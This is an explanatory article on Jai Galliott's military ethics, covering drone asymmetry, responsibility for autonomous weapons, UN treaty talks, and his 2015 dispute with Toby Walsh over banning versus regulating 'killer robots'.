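# Jai Galliott on military robots and the case for regulating autonomous weapons

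## Who Jai Galliott is and what the dispute over autonomous weapons is about

Jai Galliott is an Australian military ethicist and former naval officer who once supported the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Since 2015 he has argued that governments should regulate these weapons instead.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have used limited versions for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Campaigners worry about the spread of this capability to weapons that target people on land. Many governments now want a treaty, but others, including the United States and Russia, resist new binding rules.

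### Career

Galliott was an officer in the Royal Australian Navy before his doctorate. He calls his service "a brief stint in the military" in a profile he wrote for the IEEE SSIT, an engineers' society concerned with the social effects of technology. His doctorate, from Macquarie University in Sydney, was on unmanned systems, meaning vehicles and weapons with no person aboard. In *Military robots*, Galliott (2014) treated citizens, the state and its armed forces as parties to a kind of contract, and asked what that contract permits when machines take over some of the danger. He found that robots move risk from some combatants to others and, more worryingly, onto civilians. He suggested that their role in combat might need to be much smaller than people often assumed.

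By 2015 Galliott was a research fellow in Indo-Pacific defence at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), which has a campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra. He went on to lead its Values in Defence and Security Technology Group, which UNSW advertised as the country's only team devoted to building an organisation's values into new military and security products. His later proposals for building ethical limits into weapons continue that work. In 2018–19 he was a fellow at the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, and was also running a project for the US Department of Defense. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Jai Galliott*, an undated biography from about 2021, also lists a fellowship at Oxford's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs and describes him as still directing the Canberra group. No reliable public source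 states what post he holds in 2026.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most military drones are not autonomous weapons. A pilot, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, watches the camera feed, chooses the target and fires, though the aircraft may hold its own course or fly itself home if the radio link fails. Such drones raise moral questions because their pilots are safe, but those questions are separate from the ones about autonomy.

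A warship's close-in gun is a harder case. Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, described the type the Australian Navy uses as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. It can fire thousands of rounds a minute under manual or computer control. In automatic mode, the system itself searches for targets, detects them, assesses the threat, aims and destroys. The US Navy has used one such gun, the Phalanx, since 1980, according to *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, a debate among three writers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that followed the open letter of 2015.

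Other weapons search for their own targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die this way. The operators had chosen the area, and AI identified the targets within it. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." A Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 killed three civilians. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, reports that the drones were beyond their operators' control and had been trained to find fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside people running for shelter.

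The close-in gun and the Bakhmut drones both pick a target and fire without human approval. The gun stays on its ship and shoots at fast objects over open water, where a civilian is unlikely to be, while the drones cross land where people live. Much of the dispute over definitions is about whether a weapon's targets and surroundings belong in its definition or in the rules for its use.

After years of struggling with the wording, diplomats in the UN's expert group settled on a definition in September 2026. It covers a weapon, along with any technological components "operating together" with it, if the combination is "capable" of identifying a target, choosing it and attacking it with deadly results while no operator intervenes. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari finds this a mixed success. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling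 text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination, which Sari thinks excluded equipment with no real link to the weapon. Under the looser phrase, a network in which different sensors find the target on different days might count as one weapon system. The word "capable" broadens the definition further. A sensor might need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons, merely because it could supply data for a strike. It is also unclear whether the definition covers the close-in gun, which normally shoots at missiles but could bring down a crewed aircraft.

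### In the loop, on the loop

Soldiers and engineers often describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A person is *in the loop* when the weapon cannot fire until that person approves. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence works roughly this way. It runs by itself until it detects a threat, and then a human must quickly decide whether to fire. A person is *on the loop* when the weapon will fire unless that person stops it, as when a sailor watches a close-in gun in automatic mode. If nobody can step in after launch, the human is *out of the loop*.

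These labels don't show how much judgement a person exercises. An operator who approves strike after strike based on a coloured box on a screen is formally in the loop, and a supervisor with two seconds to object is formally on it. Many states and campaigners therefore demand *meaningful human control*, which requires more human judgement over the use of force than pressing a button. Nobody has settled how much judgement is enough, or whether a person must exercise it at the moment of attack or can do so earlier, when choosing the area, the type of target and the time limit.

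Galliott uses the word "loop" more broadly than this. He includes the programmers and engineers who built the system, and the commander, military force and government that decided to use it, so in his view no robot really kills without human intervention. A campaigner who says that nobody is in the loop could therefore agree with him on every fact about how a given weapon works. They disagree about whether human decisions made long before an attack are enough.

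### Just war theory and the law

Galliott's arguments rely on just war theory, a set of principles for judging when a state may go to war, how it may fight and how it should end the war. Two of the principles he uses concern the decision to fight. *Just cause* requires a wrong serious enough to justify war, and the standard example is an armed attack. *Last resort* requires the state to first try any peaceful means that have a reasonable chance of success. *Proportionality* applies both to the war as a whole and to each attack within it. The war must not do more harm than the good it can achieve, and an attack must not harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage it brings.

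*Distinction* allows fighters to target combatants and military objects but not civilians. This is difficult for a machine because, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell said in a remark repeated in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate, "'combatant' is not a visual category". Someone without a uniform becomes a lawful target by taking part in the fighting, and camera images may not show whether they are doing so.

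The *moral equality of combatants* is the least intuitive of the principles. It holds that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other and the same duties of restraint, even if one side is the aggressor. The philosopher Michael Walzer, its best-known modern defender, bases it on the danger that soldiers pose to one another. Others, most notably Jeff McMahan, deny that a soldier gains a right to kill by joining an unjust war. If Walzer is right that the principle rests on mutual danger, it is hard to apply to a pilot who kills from a trailer on another continent and is in no danger.

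International humanitarian law overlaps with these principles but is not identical to them. It consists of treaties and custom that bind states in armed conflict, and it covers only conduct, including distinction, proportionality in attack, and the protection of medical sites and people who surrender. It has no rule of just cause or last resort, and it binds aggressor and defender alike. A different part of international law, centred on the UN Charter, governs the decision to use force. Humanitarian law's proportionality rule forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Where no treaty covers a case, the Martens Clause applies the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, thinks fully autonomous weapons would probably meet neither standard.

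So a strike can be lawful and still wrong, and making a weapon comply with the law does not settle the moral question. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs, Elke Schwarz proposes asking whether present choices are leading to a more violent future instead of how to make weapons legally compliant.

Outside armed conflict, the stricter standards of human rights law apply, and police may use lethal force only against an imminent threat. The American contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate pointed out that an armed drone cannot arrest anyone, so it can only kill or do nothing.

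### The campaigners and the open letter

Roboticists, ethicists and others founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations coordinated by Human Rights Watch, started in April 2013. It was modelled on earlier campaigns that won treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. In October 2013 the committee published a call for a ban on autonomous weapons from more than 270 engineers, computer scientists and other experts. Galliott was among the hundreds of people who supported both groups early on.

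Galliott publicly broke with the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). Russell and fellow AI researcher Toby Walsh presented the letter at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others among the first signatories. The total has since passed 34,000.

The letter is mostly about an arms race. Its signatories held that weapons able to "select and engage targets without human intervention" would be practical "within years, not decades", and that if one major power developed them, others would almost certainly follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare or expensive materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them. The signatories expected them to reach the black market soon afterwards, where terrorists, dictators and warlords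 could buy them for assassination or ethnic killing. They mentioned the argument that machines could spare the soldiers of the side that owns them, but worried that this would make going to war easier. Like most chemists and biologists, they wrote, most AI researchers do not want to build weapons, and they do not want others to tarnish their field by doing so.

The letter's signatories gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. Their definition has no exception for defence, but the ban they requested covers only "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Backers of the letter confirmed in The Conversation (2015) that armed forces could keep using any defensive technology they liked. A defensive close-in gun therefore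 fits the letter's definition of an autonomous weapon but falls outside the ban.

### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, explains that the convention is a framework. Its specific rules are in five protocols, including one on blinding lasers, and a sixth could cover autonomous weapons.

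The member states took up the issue in November 2013 and held their first expert meetings in 2014 and 2015. In 2016 they set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its mandate from 2023 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that left open whether the result would be binding. The group had to work by consensus, so a few determined states could hold up the rest. It finished its elements in September 2026, but Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that in November the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

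### "Ban" and "regulate"

The early campaigners for a ban wanted a new treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons to be in force before anyone fielded them. Human Rights Watch wanted the ban to cover research only if the technology could serve no other purpose or its developers explicitly intended it for such weapons. General robotics work, including military robotics, could continue.

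"Regulate" covers a wider range of views. For the British Foreign Office in 2015 it meant very little, since officials there thought humanitarian law was already sufficient. Simpson, in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, wanted serious effort put into domestic and international arms control. Of the three writers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate, Monika Chansoria favoured a framework to limit how lethal the weapons could be. Paulo Santos proposed tracking their development case by case, setting strict rules on targets, and creating a way to hold makers and users to account. Santos, a pacifist who would sign a letter against any weapon, had signed the open letter, but he expected a ban to drive development into underground laboratories. Galliott's version in 2015 started from existing law and the narrow circumstances in which navies already use their close-in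 guns.

Human Rights Watch objected that limits on where or why autonomous weapons could be used would break down under the pressure of battle, and that only a treaty would create enough stigma to restrain even the states that didn't join it.

Autonomous weapons can be both banned and regulated. The American writer in the Bulletin debate had called for a ban but thought effective legislation was necessary with or without one, because so much of the technology has civilian uses. The campaign has also moved toward combining the two. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, told Løvold in October 2026 that the time had come "to prohibit and regulate these weapons". A treaty that did both could forbid some autonomous weapons and allow others under conditions, and a supporter of regulation might accept much of it.

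## Drones, unequal risk and responsibility: work from 2012 to 2019

Galliott wrote about drones before he joined the debate over banning autonomous weapons. Drone pilots can kill people who have no way of striking back. In 2012 he argued against a philosopher who thought there was a duty to use drones because they keep pilots safe.

### The exchange with Strawser

In 2010, Bradley Strawser, of the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, based his case on what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should, other things being equal, choose a means that is just and does not make the world worse. It should also not expose that person to a risk of death, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.

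The same reasoning applies to drones. If a drone can do a job as well as a crewed aircraft, a commander who sends the crewed aircraft risks the crew's lives needlessly. The duty to avoid such risk covers only people engaged in a justified act, and it does not apply if the drone would do the job less well or if keeping soldiers safe would stop them from acting justly.

Strawser knew that many people would find this kind of killing wrong. According to the asymmetry objection, killing becomes morally doubtful when one side bears almost no physical risk. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) describes two feelings behind the objection, that drone operators treat their enemies as vermin and that the fight is unfair. Strawser answered the charge of unfairness with Jeff McMahan's rejection of the moral equality of combatants. If soldiers on the unjust side have no right to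 kill their opponents, they have no claim to a fair chance of doing so, just as bank robbers cannot complain that the police wear body armour.

Galliott (2012), in *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, replied that the moral equality of combatants is harder to overturn than Strawser supposed. He also shifted the argument from conduct in war to the decision to go to war. If the asymmetry reaches a certain level, he wrote, a state may lose its justification for going to war, and "some sort of policing action" may be all that remains.

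Galliott argues that a state's safety counts against its going to war. The philosopher Robert Mark Simpson (2015), in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, traces this argument to the principle of last resort. A state far stronger than its opponent can usually put right the wrong it has suffered without full-scale combat. If it goes to war anyway, it has skipped options it was obliged to try.

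Suppose a rich state has drones that fly too high for its poor neighbour's weapons to reach. Fighters from the neighbour have crossed the border and killed twenty people, and 200 of them are now preparing another raid from a camp. Fifteen soldiers would probably die if the state sent troops to destroy the camp, and none would die if it sent drones. If the attack is justified, Strawser's principle requires the state to use drones. Galliott first asks whether the state may attack at all. The same drones can watch the camp day and night, so the state could block the crossing and arrest the raiders as they arrive. If that would stop the raids, war is not a last resort, however few of the state's soldiers would die in it.

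Now suppose that the fighters also have rockets that reach the rich state's towns. The drone pilots are as safe as before, but civilians are dying and border patrols cannot stop the rockets. War may now be the last resort. So the gap in risk between the two sides' fighters cannot fix Galliott's threshold by itself. The threshold depends on whether the stronger state can protect its people by other means, which differs from case to case, and he gave no general measure of it. The scholar Neil Renic later placed the problem at a clearer point, in campaigns fought with drones alone, where he thinks the radical asymmetry of risk strains the moral justifications for fighting. *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, a review of his book in The Strategy Bridge, criticizes him for conflating asymmetry with wrongness. The rocket example supports this criticism, since a state could fight with drones alone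 and still have had no other way to protect its towns.

Galliott defended the moral equality of combatants against Strawser, but the argument from last resort does not need it. Someone who agrees with McMahan that only the just side may kill can still hold that the just side must first try everything short of war. Equality matters more to what the American legal scholar Paul Kahn called the paradox of riskless warfare in 2002. Like Walzer, Kahn based the right to kill on mutual danger, so a force that removes the danger to itself loses that right. Simpson thinks that a version of the paradox survives even in McMahan's framework, because a defender no longer needs to kill an aggressor who poses a negligible threat. But the threat need not be to the person who fires, since the men with the rockets greatly endanger the towns even though they pose no danger to the drone pilot.

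Policing is the weaker half of Galliott's reply. Police officers may not bomb a building just because the people inside are planning murders. They have to arrest the suspects or wait until somebody's life is in immediate danger. If the rich state policed the camp this way, its officers would have to approach 200 armed men who believed they were fighting a war. Simpson, who makes this objection to Kahn, points out that the stronger side is safe only while it uses its superior force. If it stops, the conflict may also last longer and kill more people on both sides. And if the stronger state is the aggressor, it has no right to police anyone. Galliott's proposal therefore works best at the state's own border, and much less well where somebody has to make arrests on hostile ground.

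Galliott returned to the subject later in 2012 with a four-page article, *Closing with Completeness*. Joshua Hall cites it in *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, where he sorts critics of drones into two camps. The "more leftist" critics see drones as a symptom of a world order of perpetual war and surveillance. The "more centrist" critics, of whom Galliott is Hall's example, follow Michael Walzer in arguing that drone warfare is disproportionate. They want governments to regulate drones more heavily, cut them back or outlaw them. Hall himself wants a treaty banning all armed drones. His centrist camp is broad, and Galliott belongs at its milder end. Hall emphasizes proportionality, while Simpson emphasizes last resort, but their readings can overlap because both principles apply to the decision to go to war.

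### The contract and its costs

In *Military Robots* (2015), Galliott accepted part of Strawser's conclusion on different grounds. Tim McFarland, then a doctoral candidate in law at Melbourne, explained the reasoning in a review for an IEEE magazine. Citizens entrust their security to the state because it can protect them better than anyone else can. The state reserves the right to use armed force and delegates most of its protective work to the military. In return, the military must protect citizens as effectively and efficiently as it can, counting both lives and money. If unmanned systems do this better, the state and its forces are obliged to use them. This duty is owed mainly to the citizens whom soldiers protect, rather than to the soldier whom a commander might send into danger, as in Strawser's argument.

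McFarland thought that the social contract needed more support as a foundation. Critics have long questioned whether it describes the experience of all of a state's citizens, or everything they owe one another. More recent writers doubt that the state is still its citizens' only protector, or that it alone uses armed force. Galliott defended just war theory against its critics but did not defend the contract, so McFarland was unsure how far these criticisms weaken the obligation to use unmanned systems. They affect the rest of the book less, because Galliott's reasons for restraint come from just war theory and do not depend on the contract.

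A contract between a state and its own citizens also gives foreigners no direct protection, even though the state may shift danger onto them. Galliott called this pattern a "risk economy". The sociologist Martin Shaw calls it risk transfer, in which Western forces look for ways to deliver firepower without casualties of their own, and local people bear more of the danger. Olsthoorn gives the example of NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, which killed about 500 civilians and no NATO personnel. About 35 per cent of the bombs and missiles were "smart", and the military ethicist Martin Cook noted that they would have been more precise still if the crews had flown lower, at greater risk to themselves.

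Olsthoorn thinks that drones may change the trade-off between the safety of aircrews and that of civilians seen in Kosovo, where the aircraft were crewed. A drone can fly low and slowly without risking a crew, and it can send back sharp pictures, which should help its operators to tell fighters from civilians. Insisting on a crewed aircraft could then put both the crew and the local people in more danger just to prove the crew's courage. This argument compares drone strikes with strikes by crewed aircraft, but armed forces also use drones where they would never send a crewed aircraft, as the United States did in Pakistan and Yemen. The alternative there may have been no strike at all. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, whom Hall discusses, compares drones with soldiers on foot. He puts the lethal radius of a Hellfire missile at about 15 metres and that of a grenade at 3, so a soldier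 with a grenade can be more precise but has to be there in person. Whether drones transfer risk to civilians therefore depends on what the state would otherwise have done.

Galliott also worried about what happens after the fighting. He held that a just war aims to vindicate the basic rights of societies, so the winner needs a "comprehensive ethical exit strategy". Drone strikes in the Middle East may have undermined such a strategy. Local people saw the strikes as inaccurate and disproportionate, and fear of them made it harder to gather and to rebuild civil society. He said the strikes might "create more terrorists than the number of enemy combatants they kill".

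The evidence on whether drone strikes recruit more fighters than they kill is poor. A Pakistani Taliban commander claimed that every drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families, but he had reason to exaggerate. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said he saw "little evidence" that strikes in Yemen were producing recruits for al-Qaeda's local branch. The Foreign Policy Association's *The Morality and Effectiveness of US Drone Policy* questions how many Yemenis Brennan had asked. Even if he was right, a state would still have to count the harm to civil life.

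These costs explain how Galliott could begin with an obligation to use military robots and end by suggesting a much more limited combat role for them. The obligation holds only as far as the machines protect people better, and they may not do so in a campaign that spreads danger to civilians and prolongs a conflict.

Reviewers liked the book's balance. McFarland praised it for avoiding the partisanship common in the field and thought it went beyond a survey by reconciling the arguments on both sides. In *Book Review*, the reviewer for Drone Wars, a British group that monitors armed drones, welcomed it as one of the few books to look closely at the systems themselves. The reviewer read it as a long conversation with two very different books, Christian Enemark's *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* and a collection edited by Strawser.

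### Who answers for what a machine does

Near the end of *Military Robots*, Galliott turned from remotely piloted drones to weapons that choose their own targets. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued in 2004 that machines that learn as they operate would do things for which nobody is responsible. In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea of a responsibility gap to weapons. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians, he argued, the programmer could not have predicted what the machine would learn, the commander would not have chosen the target, and nobody could meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to bear all the blame but are not responsible enough to bear it themselves. Since just war theory requires that someone answer for wrongful deaths, he concluded that using these weapons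 would be wrong.

Galliott (2015), in *Responsibility and War Machines*, began with the usual conditions for holding a person responsible. The person must have contributed to the act intentionally and freely, known the relevant facts and likely consequences, and been able to do otherwise. He accepted that unmanned systems make these conditions harder to apply, but denied that they leave a gap no one can close. He proposed assigning responsibility in advance, according to who can foresee and prevent harm, instead of only looking for someone to blame afterwards. Engineers, manufacturers, commanders and governments would each have a share. He later accused Sparrow of overlooking "the huge human element" in even the most autonomous systems. In the chapter he also wrote that "more moderate regulation" would perhaps prove more important than an outright ban, which is close to the position he took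 publicly in July 2015.

Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer programs a weapon to attack civilians, or an operator sends it on an unlawful mission, that person is responsible and there is no gap. In the hard cases, the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Forward-looking responsibility should make these cases rarer, because it gives people duties to test the weapon, limit it and keep it out of places where it might fail. But if everyone has done their duty and the weapon still kills civilians, we still face Sparrow's question of who is responsible.

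In 2021 Galliott argued that designers are not absolved when a weapon runs out of control, because they know that such failures are at least theoretically possible. This closes the responsibility gap, but it requires much less knowledge than his 2015 condition, which was knowing the relevant facts and consequences. A government could reasonably make a manufacturer pay compensation because it knew that something might go wrong, but it is harder to see how that knowledge makes an individual engineer guilty.

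Others think the responsibility gap is the wrong focus. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2015), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons would meet that test. Their focus fits Galliott's worry about risk transfer fairly well, though they were more confident of a good result.

McFarland had a narrower doubt about Galliott's claim in the book that responsibility should fall on "agents of war, whether human, machine, or some combination thereof". McFarland replied that anyone who places ethical responsibility on a machine has to explain what that means. A state that could blame its robot might stop looking for the people who sent it. By 2021 Galliott was more cautious, and wrote that autonomous systems were unlikely to be capable of morally responsible action in the near term.

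### Forge and the designer's duty

In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Galliott and Forge (2021) disagreed about whether designers should build these weapons at all if they share the responsibility for them. John Forge, a philosopher of science at Sydney University, thinks that all weapons research is wrong. He agrees with Galliott that designers are responsible for the purpose of their weapons, and he distinguishes an object's primary purpose from the other uses people find for it. An assault rifle's primary purpose is to kill or harm. People may also put a flower in its barrel or threaten to use it to stop a fight, but the threat works only because the rifle can kill.

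Forge holds that providing a means to harm is wrong unless there is good reason to think it will prevent at least as much harm. Soviet factories that built T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion met this test, but the tank's designers could not, because a design can be copied for decades. T-34s later helped to crush the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956. Designers cannot foresee every war in which their weapons will be used, so they cannot be confident that those uses will be justified.

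Galliott drew almost the reverse conclusion. He argued that people with more power and resources have a greater obligation to act when problems arise. Responsible manufacturers are well placed to anticipate harm, build in limits or refuse a project, and if they withdraw, a less reputable firm may take the work. He conceded that manufacturers sometimes put profit before morality, so governments should share the responsibility and might need to strengthen the legal review of new weapons. He also found Forge's view too black-and-white for an industry in which many people contribute to each design. He said that applying it to technology generally would mean condemning cars, because they also kill people.

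Forge is more convincing about cars, because a car's primary purpose is transport and his argument concerns only things designed to kill. He and Galliott disagree more deeply about harm that a person could have prevented. Forge thinks designers are not to blame for failing to prevent such harm, so they can always avoid blame by refusing to design weapons. Galliott thinks they owe society more than that. His view is attractive if careful designers displace careless ones, but they might just add another weapon to the world's stock.

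Galliott's position also depends on the social contract that McFarland had found undefended. He wrote that societies need people to be "tools of the state", and that it can be wrong for a designer to refuse work that everyone else has sanctioned. If the public does not endorse the war or the technology, he added, that is the politicians' responsibility, not the designer's. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that gives responsibility to whoever can foresee and prevent harm, because an engineer who sees that a government will misuse a weapon can foresee the harm and prevent it.

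### Two edited books

Galliott edited *Super Soldiers* (2015) with Mianna Lotz, who had supervised his doctorate. The book is about drugs, devices and other technologies that enhance soldiers' abilities. It covers whether soldiers can freely consent to enhancement and what the military owes them afterwards. Free consent is difficult in an organisation where soldiers must follow orders, and where those who refuse a treatment may lose a posting or let down their unit. The military may still have duties to soldiers after they leave if the effects on their bodies last.

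Simpson's chapter in the book, which gives his own view and not Galliott's, returns to the example of the camp full of armed men. If new armour and life-support systems made soldiers on the ground nearly as hard to kill as a drone pilot, they could arrest the fighters without giving up their safety, and Simpson's main objection to policing would disappear. A military that gained this advantage would also take on the burdens of law enforcement, provided it had a just cause.

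*Force Short of War in Modern Conflict* (2019), which Galliott edited alone, covers uses of force between policing and war. Walzer had suggested that states need principles for limited force, or *jus ad vim*, because some terrorist threats fall below the threshold of war but are too dangerous for ordinary law enforcement. Such principles might cover isolated drone strikes, no-fly zones, or the 2017 and 2018 air strikes that punished the use of chemical weapons in Syria. In *The Implications of Drones on the Just War Tradition* (2011), Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun had argued that drones could delay the point at which a large war becomes the last resort, by giving leaders a more proportionate way to act. That complicates Galliott's 2012 argument, since a limited strike may be one of the options a strong state should try before war.

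In his introduction, Galliott listed much the same criteria for limited force as for war, among them just cause, legitimate authority and proportionality. Ethics and Armed Forces' *Is There a Right to Use Military Force Below the Threshold* notes that he loosened one criterion slightly, asking for a reasonable "hope" of success rather than the traditional "prospect". This overlap raises the question of why limited force needs separate criteria. The British philosopher Helen Frowe had already argued against Brunstetter and Braun that separate principles are redundant, because the ordinary ones can judge force short of war.

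Brunstetter (2016), in *Jus ad Vim*, replied to Frowe and pointed to a new test of last resort that he was developing for preventive drone strikes. It permits killing members of a terrorist group as if they were enemy soldiers, as in war, but requires the due process and stricter limits on harm to bystanders that apply in law enforcement. The version that Frowe criticised, which he and Braun had published in 2013, also added its own condition that a limited strike must carry a reasonably low risk of escalating into war. Frowe's side can answer that escalation is one of the harms that proportionality already weighs, but the condition could still forbid a strike whose expected benefits outweighed that risk.

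Its value depends on what counts as escalation, which is undefined according to an article in Ethics and Armed Forces. The same article reports a suspicion that *jus ad vim* is mainly a right of the strong. After a limited strike, the drone bases remain and the surveillance flights continue, so the people below live with the prospect of another attack.

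## Regulation instead of a ban: the argument from 2015 and how it has fared

Walsh and his colleagues published the open letter on 28 July 2015. Two days later, Galliott called it "misguided and perhaps even reckless". He admitted that for much of his career he had helped to fuel "the very scare campaign that I now vehemently oppose". He gave four reasons for changing his mind but described no event that prompted it. He argued that there are always people behind a killing machine, and that navies already use such machines safely. He also argued that the signatories' real fear is of thinking robots, which he said nobody will ever build, and that bans do not stop people who break rules.

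Walsh replied in The Conversation a few days later. He called three of the four arguments false and said the one about navies missed the point.

### People behind the machine

Galliott accepted that a machine might already be able to kill without human oversight, but he denied that it could kill without human intervention, because he counted its makers and users as part of the loop. Walsh offered a counterexample, the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. He wrote that in automatic mode it finds and kills people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly raise their hands in surrender.

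Walsh meant a human act at the time of the attack, while Galliott meant any human contribution to it. In Galliott's sense the claim is true of every weapon, including a landmine, which people design and bury without controlling whom it kills.

In 2016 Galliott went further, writing in an opinion piece republished by UNSW that humans remain "in meaningful control" even if they are not present at the moment of lethal action. Early decisions can be enough where the surroundings hardly change, as on the open sea, but on a road they leave out the judgement that matters most to people who demand control over each attack. Suppose engineers train a drone to recognise army lorries, and a commander sends it to search a stretch of road for six hours. In the fifth hour, a lorry of the right type drives past carrying families out of a village. The engineers and the commander may all have done their jobs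 well, but none of them decided to attack that lorry, and distinction and proportionality depend on facts that did not exist when they made their choices.

Galliott conceded part of this in 2019. In Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*, he said that a human would always be somewhere in the loop, but in autonomous modes would be "very distant from any effect". Lorraine Finlay, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, later said that a human "somewhere in the loop is not enough", CareerSpot reported. She wanted clear human authority over decisions.

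### Guns at sea

Galliott pointed out that nobody objects to the close-in guns on warships. Walsh answered that the proposed ban would not cover these guns because they were defensive, and that a weapon's existence is no argument against banning it. Armies had anti-personnel mines long before the treaty against them, and China and the United States had developed blinding lasers before the UN ban took effect in 1998.

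Walsh is right about existing weapons, but his distinction between offence and defence is weak. The Korean sentry gun guards a border, so his proposed ban might not have covered the weapon he used to show that robots can kill unaided.

Galliott better justifies the ship's gun by arguing that the risk to civilians far out at sea is "virtually nil". The same argument supports keeping the gun out of towns. Galliott concluded that governments could rely on existing law, but humanitarian law has only general duties that apply everywhere, so confining autonomous guns to open water would require a new rule.

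### Thinking robots

Galliott thought the signatories were really worried about sentient robots. He argued that these would never exist, because people might have souls that a machine cannot copy or because some brain processes might not be computational. Walsh replied that the signatories had not discussed sentience in the letter and that "even stupid AI" in a weapon would be very bad. His example was a swarm of armed quadcopters, using technology that was almost on sale in hardware shops.

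Walsh had the stronger argument in this exchange. A weapon needs to find a target, classify it, steer towards it and fire, and it can do all of that without inner experience. The drones that struck the field near Bakhmut in 2024, for example, did not have to be conscious to select their targets.

In his 2016 article, Galliott predicted that machines would always lack consciousness and "genuine human-level decision-making capability", and inferred that they would never kill entirely outside human control. Whether a machine could be conscious is still an open question, but later developments count against his prediction about capability. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, cites press reports that US forces used Anthropic's language model Claude for intelligence assessments and for planning strikes in Iran in 2026. Researchers at Georgetown University found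 that the Chinese military was building prototypes of AI to pilot unmanned combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets. Even if the prediction about capability had held, Galliott's inference would fail, because a simple machine can also escape its operator's control.

### Rule-breakers

Galliott called UN bans "virtually useless" and told readers to ask anyone who had lost a leg to a recently laid mine. Walsh listed bans that had worked, on biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. He wrote that stigma had limited the use of chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions even where states broke the bans or refused to join them, and that states had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines.

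Armed groups do ignore such treaties. In a paper for the UN weapons convention, Australia (2025) attributed more than 40 per cent of civilian casualties from explosive weapons worldwide to improvised bombs. But if rule-breaking makes a ban useless, it makes regulation useless too, because a militia that ignores a ban will also ignore a rule that it must test its drones and keep them away from towns.

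In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Unlike Galliott's "bad guys", they left openly, by the procedure the treaty provides, because they no longer wanted to do without a weapon that their neighbour was using. Their departure is a stronger argument against a ban than the one he made in 2015. Regulation would let a law-abiding state keep autonomous weapons to deter an enemy that cheats, which would give the state less reason to leave. This advantage shrinks as the rules get stricter, since a state under threat may also abandon a costly testing regime.

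Walsh's main complaint was that Galliott had not said where he thought an AI arms race would end. The signatories feared it would end in disaster. Galliott had asked for "more effective and practical regulation" without describing any.

### The Oxford collection

Galliott edited *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) for Oxford University Press with Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell. They thought the public had seen a one-sided picture and wanted to "return some balance to the debate". Galliott wrote or co-wrote five of the book's 17 chapters.

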